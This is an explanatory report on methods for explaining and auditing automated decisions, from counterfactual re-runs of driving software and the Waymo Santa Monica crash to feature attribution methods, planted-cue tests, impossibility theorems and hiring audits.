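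The solver's answers distinguish the standard car from the pathological one, but a verbal explanation might not. Judson and colleagues point out that a truthful explanation from either car could be that going straight would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal.

| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car enter the junction? | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 4 seconds |
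| Would it have entered whatever the other car was signalling? | No | Yes | Yes | About 8 seconds |
| Would it have entered whatever the other car was signalling, and from any position between 1.0 and 1.5? | No | Yes | No | About 3 to 4 minutes |

The standard car entered because of the turn signal, since with a different signal it could have waited. The impatient and pathological cars would have entered whatever the signal, and they differ only when the other car's position can vary too. The impatient car still always enters, but the solver found scenes in which the pathological car waits, which is consistent with holding back to let another driver pass in front of it. Judson and colleagues use "purpose" to describe how a program behaves across many situations, without implying that the car has intentions in any human sense. They leave the consequences for the company that released it to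 be settled by law.

The same questions could help divide responsibility between companies. In a second, hypothetical example, a roadside system warns a car about a cyclist when it is actually a pedestrian who is crossing behind a truck. If the warning made the car brake, and a correct warning would have made it brake harder, the roadside system bears much of the blame. If the car would have done the same regardless of the message, the mistake had little effect and attention should turn to the car.

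Because soid analyses the whole program, it can find faults outside the learned model. Judson and colleagues also tested a program that classified people's health risk. The program was written for weights in kilograms and heights in metres but received pounds and inches, so it calculated a body mass index that was far too low. The learned model worked correctly on the numbers it received. The solver took about four seconds to establish that some other weight would have changed one person's classification from low risk to high. That result gives an investigator a reason to check how the program handles weight.

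The method is still far from able to analyse a robotaxi. Allowing one position to vary multiplied the running time by 20 to 30, because the number of routes through the code rose from 3 to 19 and arithmetic with decimals is slow to analyse. Adding an irrelevant third car roughly doubled the time. These tests used small learned models in a toy driving simulator, and soid does not yet support deep neural networks. In many such networks, each unit acts like an if-statement with two outcomes, so a network with only 100 units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to check. Judson and colleagues suggest that specialised solvers for neural networks could help, but call this an open problem.

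Soid also assumes that the program contains no randomness, and that the program and log an investigator receives are the ones from the crash. Companies have cheated in similar ways before, by fitting cars with "defeat devices" that changed how the engine behaved during emissions tests. Soid proves only what the car would have decided. It avoids modeling other drivers by holding the rest of the world fixed after the chosen moment, so it can't show whether braking would have prevented the crash.

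### Explanations from the planner's own simulations

Some planners already simulate alternatives while the car is driving. One, IGP2, predicts where nearby vehicles are probably heading by assuming their drivers behave sensibly. It then simulates many sequences of manoeuvres against those predictions and scores each on factors such as time, jerkiness and whether it ends in a collision. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) presents XAVI, a system that turns these simulations into sentences.

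In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the automated car and slows down to turn right. The automated car moves to the left lane, and a passenger asks why it didn't carry on straight. XAVI finds the most likely outcome among the simulations in which the car went straight, ranks the parts of the score by how much they changed, and identifies which vehicle's behaviour mattered. It reports that the car would probably have arrived later because the vehicle ahead was likely to change lanes and turn off. When the researchers varied the starting positions and speeds over ten runs, XAVI also reported that going straight could have caused a collision.

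XAVI's explanations come from the same simulations the planner used, so there is more reason to think they are faithful than if a separate model had produced them. But Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of faithfulness, and some of the causes XAVI gives are doubtful. In their second scenario, the car needs to turn right at a junction to reach its goal. According to XAVI's explanation, going straight would have made the car miss its goal because another vehicle was turning left. The car would have missed its goal because straight ahead was the wrong way, and the researchers note that the other vehicle was not directly responsible.

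Their measure of which vehicles mattered is based on how much the planner's choices vary with the different things a vehicle might do. If the planner predicts that a vehicle will do only one thing, the measure is zero, and XAVI can't determine whether that vehicle had any influence. A truck that is certain to block the road could therefore be left out of the explanation. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest planning again with each vehicle removed in turn, which would be more reliable but slow.

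For a crash investigator, the larger limitation is that XAVI's explanations repeat the planner's mistakes. If Uber's software had included something similar in Tempe, it might have explained that the car kept its speed because the object ahead was stationary. That would have accurately reported the software's prediction, but the prediction was wrong. XAVI also can't explain anything about a manoeuvre the planner never tried. Soid can assess scenes that the car never predicted, but it gives narrow yes-or-no answers, while XAVI gives a readable reason. Newer driving models can write their own what-if reasoning, but *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) found that hiding an accident's real cause changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding something irrelevant, so such text can't replace re-running the decision.

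### Waymo's attentive human

Investigators can also keep the scene the same and replace the driver. In the Santa Monica crash, the car hit the student at 6 mph. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) claimed that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit the student at about 14 mph. That figure comes from computer modelling, as Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) notes.

Waymo doesn't name the model, but Koopman suggests in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the company's stance follows its NIEON model ("Non-Impaired, with Eyes always on the cONflict"). A model of this kind takes the positions and speeds from the crash and replaces the driving software with a simulated driver who is sober and already looking at the right spot. Once the child becomes visible, the simulated driver brakes after a human response time, and the model calculates the speed at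 contact.

The result is very sensitive to the human's response time. If both drivers brake steadily at about 0.7 g, a human who starts braking roughly 0.3 seconds later than the car accounts for the whole difference between 6 and 14 mph. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the human would have hit her at between 9 and 10 mph, and with a delay of 0.5 seconds, at the full 17 mph. Waymo's post does not give the response time it used.

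Waymo calls the model "peer-reviewed", but the post doesn't identify the paper or name anyone outside the company who validated it. Peer reviewers can judge whether a method is sound, but they don't usually check the figures a company later enters for a particular crash. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed, so it doesn't confirm the 6 mph figure either.

If the figures are right, the faster braking made the collision much less severe for the student, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph. Koopman objects that the comparison starts too late. The simulated human arrives beside the queue at 17 mph, just as the car did, so the model can't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly. He argues that a child stepping out from between vehicles is an ordinary event at school drop-off, and that a competent driver adjusts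 to that risk before anyone appears.

The car had many conditions to adjust to. When it opened its investigation, NHTSA (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator, noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to the NTSB, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. Koopman quotes NHTSA as asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given where it was and who was around.

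Driving slightly slower might have prevented the collision. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The Waymo braked from 17 to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 289 − 36 = 253. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at up to √253, or about 15.9 mph. A car travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone the Waymo had just left, would therefore have stopped before reaching her. This is a rough calculation from Waymo's rounded speeds, but it suggests that slowing by 2 mph beforehand could have helped her more than the car's faster reaction did.

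In Waymo's defence, the car was travelling at 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit, and plenty of human drivers would have gone faster. Koopman concedes that outsiders don't know whether the car had adapted its speed. The school's surveillance camera may show how fast other drivers passed the same queue, which would at least establish what speed was normal there.

A re-run could test whether the car had made any allowance for the school run. Investigators would replay its approach without the queue, the children and the crossing guard. If the software then drives at 25 mph, it had slowed down for them. If it still drives at 17 mph, it probably hadn't, and the car may have been going that slowly only because it was still accelerating after turning a corner.

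## Scores that assign a decision to its inputs

Re-running a decision works best when the investigator already suspects a particular fact. But a job application can contain hundreds of facts and a camera image millions of pixels, too many to consider individually. Feature attribution methods score each input's share in one decision, so an investigator can start with the inputs that have the largest scores. *Explainable AI in employment decision-making* (Fabeyo, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of hiring systems and found that researchers most often used two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME.

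Most of these methods compare the person or scene with a reference case, called the baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether an employment gap looks like the reason for a rejection or looks irrelevant.

### One rejection, two accounts

Suppose a hiring tool uses this formula and rejects anyone who scores below 3:

Score = 10 × skill match − 4 × years of employment gap

A candidate with a skill match of 0.9 and a two-year gap scores 9 − 8 = 1, so the tool rejects her. An attribution divides the difference between her score and the baseline's score among the inputs.

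| Baseline | Baseline's score | Share of skill match | Share of gap | Candidate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (match 0.6, gap 0.5 years) | 4 | +3 | −6 | 1 |
| Average applicant with a two-year gap (match 0.6, gap 2 years) | −2 | +3 | 0 | 1 |

Both rows are arithmetically correct. In the first, her gap lowered her score by 6 points, more than her skills raised it. In the second, neither the gap nor any other input lowered her score, although the tool still rejected her. The second row explains only why she scored higher than other people with two-year gaps.

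An employer could therefore truthfully report that the gap contributed nothing to her score. An investigator who suspects that the tool penalises people who have been ill needs the first baseline, because the second already includes the penalty. Analysts of outcome statistics face the same choice when they decide whether to control for employment gaps.

A counterfactual explanation doesn't need a baseline. With a gap of 1.5 years, the candidate would have scored 9 − 6 = 3 and passed. Better skills alone would not have been enough, because she would have needed a match of 1.1 and the scale presumably ends at 1. But she would also have passed with a perfect match and a gap of 1.75 years, so whoever writes the explanation still has to choose which facts to change. The candidate can't shorten a past gap, so the explanation is poor advice, but it gives her something specific to dispute.

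Unlike the attribution, the counterfactual also depends on the pass mark. For example, a second candidate has a two-year gap and a skill match of only 0.2. His gap also gets −6 when measured against the average applicant, but without any gap he would have scored 2 and still failed.

### Shapley values

In this formula, each input adds or subtracts its own amount, so the shares are easy to calculate. In a learned model, the effect of one input often depends on another. Suppose the tool also deducts 2 points from anyone who has both a skill match above 0.8 and a gap of more than a year. The first candidate now scores −1, which is 5 points below the average applicant, and it isn't obvious which input to assign the 2-point deduction to.

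In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort, which is the same kind of problem. Applied to a model, his method switches the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to the candidate's and records how much each switch changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each input. If the skill match is switched first, it adds 3 points and the gap then subtracts 8. In the other order, the gap subtracts 6 and the skill match then adds 1. The averages are +2 for the skill match and −7 for the gap, so each input gets half of the extra penalty.

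In symbols, the share of input j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out j. Here v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in the score when j is added to S. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

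*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists four properties of Shapley values, which divide the difference between a model's score and a baseline among the inputs. The shares add up to that difference, and inputs with identical effects get equal shares. An input that never changes the score gets zero. If a model adds together the scores of two smaller models, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley values to machine learning.

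The formula doesn't define what it means for an input to be unknown. Suppose the original tool also receives each applicant's graduation year but never uses it. One version of the method fills in unknown inputs with values from other applicants, chosen without regard to the known inputs, so graduation year gets a score of exactly zero.

Another version uses the average score of the applicants who share the known values. If people who graduated in the candidate's year have an average gap of one year, against half a year for everyone, then learning her graduation year lowers her expected score by 2 points. Once her own gap is known, the year makes no further difference. Averaged over the orders, the year gets −1 and the gap −5. For the same model, an expert using this version would assign some of the blame to an input closely tied to age, while an expert using the other version would assign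 it none. The inputs on a résumé are rarely independent of one another, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

Shapley values are also slow to calculate exactly. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion sets to consider, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or trains a second model to predict them.

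### LIME and heat maps

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, such as a job application. The software makes many altered copies of the application and scores each one with the model. It then finds the linear formula that best predicts those scores, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

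The result depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose a tool ignores gaps of up to a year and deducts 4 points for each year beyond that. For someone with a two-year gap, copies with gaps of 1.5 to 2.5 years would give the correct penalty of 4 points a year. Copies spread evenly from zero to four years would give about 3.4. For someone with a six-month gap, copies that stay below one year would suggest that gaps never affect the score.

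For images, attribution software usually displays the numbers as a heat map, with brighter colours on the pixels that get larger shares. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image with random noise added. Occlusion covers or removes part of the scene and measures how much the output changes.

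Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one and multiplies the total for each pixel by how far that pixel differs from the baseline. The usual baseline is a black image, so any pixel that is black in the real image gets a score of zero. The method could therefore give a pedestrian's dark coat on a night-time street a score of zero, even if the coat made the car brake.

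### Methods that disagree

In the worked rejection, the ranking of the two inputs depends on the calculation, because each calculation measures something different about the same formula. The gradient is 10 for the skill match and −4 for the gap, so skill ranks first. Shapley values against the average applicant are +3 for skill and −6 for the gap, so the gap ranks first. Against an applicant with no matching skills and no gap, they are +9 and −8, so skill ranks first again.

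Attribution methods also differ widely in practice. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. In that comparison, the typical correlation between two methods' rankings of the inputs to the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. More computing power won't remove the disagreement, because no attribution method can satisfy every reasonable requirement at once.

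Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report the baseline and other assumptions behind every attribution. In a lawsuit, it would also help if the experts had to choose these assumptions before seeing the results. Otherwise, each side can try several baselines and submit the one that suits it.

### Auditing one hiring decision at a time

Barach's audit flags a hiring decision if replacing the applicant's protected details changes the outcome. It also fits a linear formula to the scores and uses the weights to attribute the decision to particular factors.

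For the main test, Barach trained a simple model on US census records to stand in for a hiring tool, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful application. Barach counted education, weekly hours and type of employer as qualifications, and sex, race and being over forty as protected details. The method flagged 8.0% of the decisions. In 0.9%, the applicant failed but would have passed with the protected details replaced.

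The other 7.1% must have changed from a pass to a rejection, which is odd for a test meant to find people the model treated unfairly. The most likely reason is that people over forty tend to earn more, so treating them as younger lowered their scores. Employers who discriminate by age usually favour the young, so census income is a poor substitute for hiring data when testing for age bias.

In one case, an applicant failed with a score of 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 with the protected details replaced. The explanation attributes 9.83 points of the loss to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race. Those add up to 21.5 of the roughly 38 points lost, leaving more than 16 unexplained, probably because a linear formula can't fully describe a model in which the same change matters more for some applicants than for others. The flag itself doesn't have this problem because it comes from running the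 real model twice.

Barach also tested whether attributions alone could identify the decisions that protected inputs had changed. He ranked decisions by the share of the total attribution that came from protected inputs. Given one changed and one unchanged decision, this ranking put the changed one higher only about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The share was often large for people who, like the candidate with a skill match of 0.2, would have failed anyway.

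When Barach reversed all the flagged decisions, the impact ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.449 for sex and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race. The published figures imply that women's pass rate rose only from about 1.4% to 3.6%, while men's fell from about 18% to 8%, so much of the improvement for sex came from rejecting men who had passed.

Both ratios are still far below the four-fifths threshold because qualifications can carry information about protected traits. If women in the data worked fewer paid hours on average, a model that rewards long hours would still favour men after the audit replaced everyone's sex. Barach's method never changes an input the auditor has labelled a qualification. The audit would therefore miss an employment gap if the employer persuaded the auditor to label it a qualification, just as the gap disappeared from the explanation of the worked rejection when the baseline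 had the same gap.

### Planting a wrong cue

Researchers usually can't check an attribution on a real model because they don't know what the model relies on. They can instead train a model to rely on an irrelevant cue and test whether the attribution reveals it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. In one experiment, a model sorted hand X-rays by stage of development. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so the model could recognise that group from the tag alone. Other experiments used a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed the model's answer to the matching group more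 than 85% of the time. They also trained normal models, which changed their answers less than 10% of the time.

They then compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match. The table shows the results for images with the tag.

| Heat-map method | Hands: model relies on tag | Hands: normal model | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: normal model |
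|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it, and in the dog photographs the maps differed little between the two cases. An investigator who saw a bright tag on one of these maps could easily conclude, wrongly, that a normal model relied on it. Blur was harder to detect even when the model relied on it, with similarities of 0.13 to 0.21 for the hand X-rays.

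Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge models that identified dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw SmoothGrad heat maps, some another kind of explanation, and some only the model's predictions. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible irrelevant cues.

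For a model that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who saw heat maps, with or without the warning. The heat maps seem to have made people less confident in the bad model, but not enough to reject it. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a model responds to a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. A user can test for a hospital tag with TCAV only if someone has already thought of hospital tags as a possible cue.

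Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. In their test, heat maps made of random noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue. This casts serious doubt on the absolute numbers in the table, and the measure may also be too crude to distinguish a normal model from one that relies on the tag.

Cardozo and colleagues instead trained 100 models that relied on a planted cue and 100 that didn't, using images of simple shapes. They then trained another program to tell from a heat map which kind of model had produced it. On models it had not seen before, the program was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise spread across the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. The heat maps contained evidence of the cue, but often in a form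 people couldn't see.

This result would be hard to use in an investigation. The program learned from dozens of models that relied on the same cue, while a crash investigator has one model and doesn't know what the cue is.

Newer tests vary how much the model relies on the cue instead of comparing only two extremes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in varying proportions of the training images. As the patch became more common, the models increasingly misclassified ships with the patch as dogs, and a larger share of the most important pixels fell inside it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a coloured block in anything from none to all of the training images, then checked whether the attribution to genuine features fell as the model relied more on the block. A method that passes this kind of test can show both whether and how heavily a model relies on a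 cue.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) objects that most researchers inspect heat maps one image at a time, without a statistical test. It proposes dividing every image into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance and comparing the rankings across whole datasets. This makes sense for a cue that stays in one place, such as a tag in the corner of an X-ray, but it would be harder to find a cue whose position varies between images, such as a mailbox beside a road.

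*UNMASK* (2026) applies a similar idea to text, which is closer to résumé screening. It looks for examples where a surface cue is present but the correct answer contradicts it. Suppose most successful résumés in the training data mention lacrosse. An auditor would examine the unsuccessful ones that mention it and check whether the model wrongly predicts success for them more often than for other unsuccessful résumés. If it does, the auditor can test the suspicion by editing the text and re-running the model. The evidence comes from that re-run, because an attribution score or a search like this one only suggests what to test.

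### What heat maps reveal about driving models

A driving model that learns by imitating people can easily pick up the wrong cue. If the drivers in its training data often slowed down near a particular building, it may learn to brake for the building instead of the junction beside it. A heat map ought to help here, since it would highlight the building.

Many driving models use attention weights, which control how much information flows from each part of the input into the output and can look like a ready-made heat map. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) cites Kim and Canny's 2017 finding that maps of these weights often highlighted parts of the road scene containing no objects. Those areas may have been irrelevant, although an empty stretch of road can also matter to a driver.

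Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested attention in PlanT 2.0, an open-source driving model that receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, using more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They removed each object in turn and ran the model again. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. The thresholds had to be that high because listing the same objects in a different order sometimes changed the plan by nearly as much.

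On straight roads with one lane in each direction, attention identified the relevant object 98.3% of the time. In more complicated scenes where two objects mattered, it identified only about 48% of them. In one example at an intersection, attention was on a car ahead that was already leaving rather than on the vehicle crossing the model's path. Attention also picked out many objects that made little difference. Even at the setting with the fewest false alarms, when it picked out a single object on a simple straight road, that object was relevant only 28% of the time.

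The researchers suggest that the model learned to attend to whatever is directly ahead because it was imitating a program that sets its speed based on what is there. An investigator who looked only at the attention weights would therefore tend to blame the vehicle in front, whether or not that vehicle had affected the decision.

Removing objects one at a time can miss objects that affect the decision. If two pedestrians are crossing side by side and the car would brake for either one alone, removing one changes nothing, so neither counts as relevant. Shapley values would give each pedestrian half the credit, because they also include each one's effect when the other is absent.

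*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) trains a small model to predict how much removing an object would affect the car, then uses it to produce a different kind of heat map, which shows the positions where an object would matter most. The model is fast enough to run while driving, but an investigator who has time would do better to remove the object and run the driving software itself.

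Even a correct measure of influence can't show whether the influence was justified. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an artificial planner that braked for real hazards but also for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. A test that removed each object and measured the change in the plan found 92% of the cases where the planner relied on one of these wrong cues. But only 34% of the objects it flagged were wrong cues, because vehicles and pedestrians that the planner rightly braked for also had a large influence.

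The researchers, who work for the carmaker Geely, added a physics-based rule that estimates from an object's position, speed and type whether it could affect the car. Objects that influence the plan when, by this estimate, they shouldn't are flagged. With this addition, 95% of the flags were correct, and the method still found 89% of the wrong cues. The researchers designed both the method and the test, and the planted cues were mostly stationary objects beside the road, which the rule recognises best.

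An audit of SparseDrive, a real end-to-end driving model, on recorded drives found that objects that could physically matter had, on average, 9.5 times as much influence on its plan as those that couldn't. In some frames, though, an apparently irrelevant object changed the plan as much as a genuine hazard did. Removing such objects changed the model's standard accuracy scores by less than 0.1 metres, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed their influence.

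The physics rule would be risky to apply to a crash like the one in Santa Monica, because it gives little weight to a stationary vehicle outside the car's path. A planner that slows beside a queue of parked cars because a child might step out would therefore seem to rely on the wrong cue. Guo and colleagues' optional repair, which hides the flagged objects from the planner, could stop the planner from slowing there.

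## What has been proved about the limits of explanations

Computer scientists have proved that some failures of attribution methods are permanent, because the scores don't contain the information people want from them. Without such a proof, a method that fails in an experiment may only need more work. The proofs depend on assumptions about the model and the question, and they don't rule out direct tests.

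### Same attribution, opposite response

The rejected candidate in the worked example had a skill match of 0.9 and a two-year employment gap. She scored 1, and the pass mark was 3. Suppose everyone agrees that the baseline for comparison is an applicant with a skill match of 0.6 and no gap. The table shows three tools that treat skills identically but gaps differently.

| How the tool treats gaps | Effect at 1.5 years | Effect at 2 years | Effect at 2.5 years | Share attributed to her gap |
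|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A deducts 4 points a year | −6 | −8 | −10 | −8 |
| Tool B deducts 12 points over the first year, then gives back 4 a year | −10 | −8 | −6 | −8 |
| Tool C deducts 8 points over the first year, then nothing more | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

All three tools give her a score of 1, and all three attributions give her gap −8. With tool A, she would have passed if her gap had been six months shorter. With tool B, she would have passed if her gap had been six months longer, and a shorter gap would have made her score worse. With tool C, neither change would have mattered. Tool B is odd but not absurd, since a model could learn that pattern from a company whose best employees had taken two years out for a degree.

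*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers methods that meet two conditions, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The shares must add up to the difference from the baseline, as Shapley values do. And if a model adds up a separate amount for each input, each input must get the share it would get on its own.

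The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the investigator is asking about, and that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave one way near the candidate and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear formulas aren't. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the candidate and any attribution, some model in the family has both that behaviour and that attribution.

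### What "no better than guessing" means

Suppose an investigator follows the rule that a negative share means a shorter gap would have helped. She doesn't know which model she has, so she wants a rule that works for all of them, one that lets her correctly answer "yes" for models like tool A and "no" for models like tool B.

If she tossed a coin, she would be right half the time for each kind. If she always said "yes", she would be right every time for the first kind and never for the second. Either way, the two success rates add up to 100%. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule using only the attribution can guarantee a higher total. Tools A and B both have an attribution of −8, so any such rule has to treat them alike.

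This guarantee concerns the worst case, and explanation methods might do better on models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues trained small neural networks on five sets of tabular data, one of them about credit approvals, and three sets of images. They tested how well the methods could be used to determine whether increasing an input would raise the output more than decreasing it would, and whether the model was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the case, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images, every method was close to guessing.

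### Asking the question directly

The theorem does not rule out an investigator changing the gap to 18 months and running the tool again, which would immediately distinguish the three tools. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model.

There is also a proof of how many queries are enough to tell whether an input matters anywhere within a given range. If the model's score can't jump abruptly, any effect of a given size must show up across some minimum part of the range. If that part is a tenth, each randomly chosen value has at least a 10% chance of revealing the effect, so 22 queries will find it at least 90% of the time (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). An input that has no effect never causes a false alarm. The number of queries grows steeply when several inputs vary together, and an example with ten inputs needs roughly 20,000. An auditor with access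 to the software could run that many, but an applicant could not. The auditor would also need the scores, because a pass-or-fail result jumps at the cut-off.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extended the negative results to counterfactual explanations. They start with all the models that could have made the decision and remove those whose decision would have been explained differently. The explanation is informative if the remaining set of models is less flexible, meaning that it can't fit random data as well as the full set. By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, as is SHAP if the model could be any decision tree.

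If the candidate would have passed with a gap of 18 months, that counterfactual remains true however complicated the model is. But without further assumptions, an investigator can't infer from it what the model would decide for a gap of 17 months or for another applicant. Günther and colleagues show that explanations become informative if the company also discloses that its model is simple, that the model's outputs change only gradually as the inputs change, or that the explanation holds for a range of similar cases. If the company discloses such a range, an investigator could test cases within it, and any that contradicted the explanation would show that the company's claim is wrong.

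### When the company explains itself

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations suit a developer who is looking for a bug and wants the most useful explanation available. They argue that these explanations can't settle a lawsuit over a rejected job application, where the employer wants an explanation that the applicant can't use.

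The employer can choose the explanation method, its settings, the data used for comparison and, to some extent, the model itself. There is often no agreed standard for calling one of these choices wrong. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a standard credit dataset with 20 inputs. An employer with that many to choose from could truthfully tell an applicant that she would have passed with one more software certificate, without mentioning that a shorter employment gap would also have been enough. Companies can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

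Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for a decision. This is right for questions such as how much each input contributed, or which of 100 counterfactuals to report. But whether a particular applicant would have passed with a shorter employment gap does have a definite answer, at least if the software contains no randomness. An examiner can check a company's explanations only if she can query its system, and Bordt and colleagues say that she should then ignore the explanations and test the decisions herself.

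Applicants without that access might try to check the explanations by pooling them. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claims against Workday, for example. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies this approach for explanations that describe a model with a simple rule that holds only for similar cases. To check such a rule, the group needs the decisions on several people the rule covers. If a rule has ten conditions on unrelated inputs, and a tenth of applicants meet each one, it covers only one applicant in ten billion. Even the 1.1 billion rejected applications that Workday told the court about would probably include none from anyone else the rule covers.

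The result assumes that the group has to rely on whoever applied. An auditor who can submit invented applications can create as many similar cases as she needs. The proof also doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't state a range of similar cases. But the result is a strong reason not to assume that applicants can verify the explanations in their rejection letters among themselves.

### Equally accurate models, different reasons

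Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" when equally accurate models make different predictions about the same people. Suppose two hiring models each correctly predict how 90 out of 100 past employees turned out. One wrongly marks down ten people with employment gaps, and the other wrongly marks down ten career changers. The developer can't choose between them on accuracy, and which one the training produces may depend on something as arbitrary as a random seed.

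If the developer releases the first model and it rejects a good applicant because of her gap, "the gap" is a faithful explanation, but it leaves out that an equally accurate model would have accepted her. That fact could help her case, because it suggests the employer didn't need to penalise gaps to predict performance.

Bordt and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a linear formula and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. On diabetes data, the two models performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of predictions. If two hiring models agreed that often, the choice between them would decide the result for 60 of every 1,000 applicants. Even when the diabetes models made the same prediction, SHAP could give quite different explanations for it. In a test on credit data with another pair of models, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked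 for the other.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as graduation year and years of experience. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on graduation year, and the next may produce one that relies on experience. A ranking of inputs by importance that is faithful to each model will change when the developer retrains the model. Averaging over many trained models makes the ranking stable, but the two inputs then tie.

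If an explanation scores two inputs equally and both reveal age, that tie may be good enough for an age-discrimination claim. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that separate scores can fail even for very simple functions when some inputs are correlated, and it recommends giving related inputs a joint score. An expert could score all the age-related inputs on a résumé together. The joint score wouldn't show which of them the model used, but it would be less likely to change after retraining.

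### When explanations save an auditor work

Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who sends cases to a company's hidden model and receives a decision and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether changing one input, such as a zip code that may be a proxy for race, can ever change the decision.

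For a linear model, one query is enough to reveal the inputs' relative weights if the explanation is the nearest case with a different result, because that case changes each input in proportion to its weight. The second candidate had a skill match of 0.2 and a two-year gap. Under the worked example's formula, his nearest passing case has a skill match about 0.78 higher and a gap about 0.31 years shorter, the same 10-to-4 ratio as the formula's weights. His graduation year stays the same, so the auditor knows that the tool ignores it for every applicant.

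For a decision tree, the explanation is the series of branches that led to the decision. The table compares the average number of queries needed with these explanations to the number needed when testing random pairs of cases that differ only in the input of interest.

| Data and input of interest | Branching points and endpoints in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries without |
|---|---|---|---|
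| Census incomes, gender | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Credit defaults, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

This reduction in queries depends on the company telling the truth and the auditor knowing what kind of model the company uses. If the company answers every query with a model other than its real one, the auditor can't tell, so Yadav and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party hold the real model. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, checking the explanations can take more queries than testing random pairs. The audit establishes that an input can change a decision, but not how many applicants it affects.

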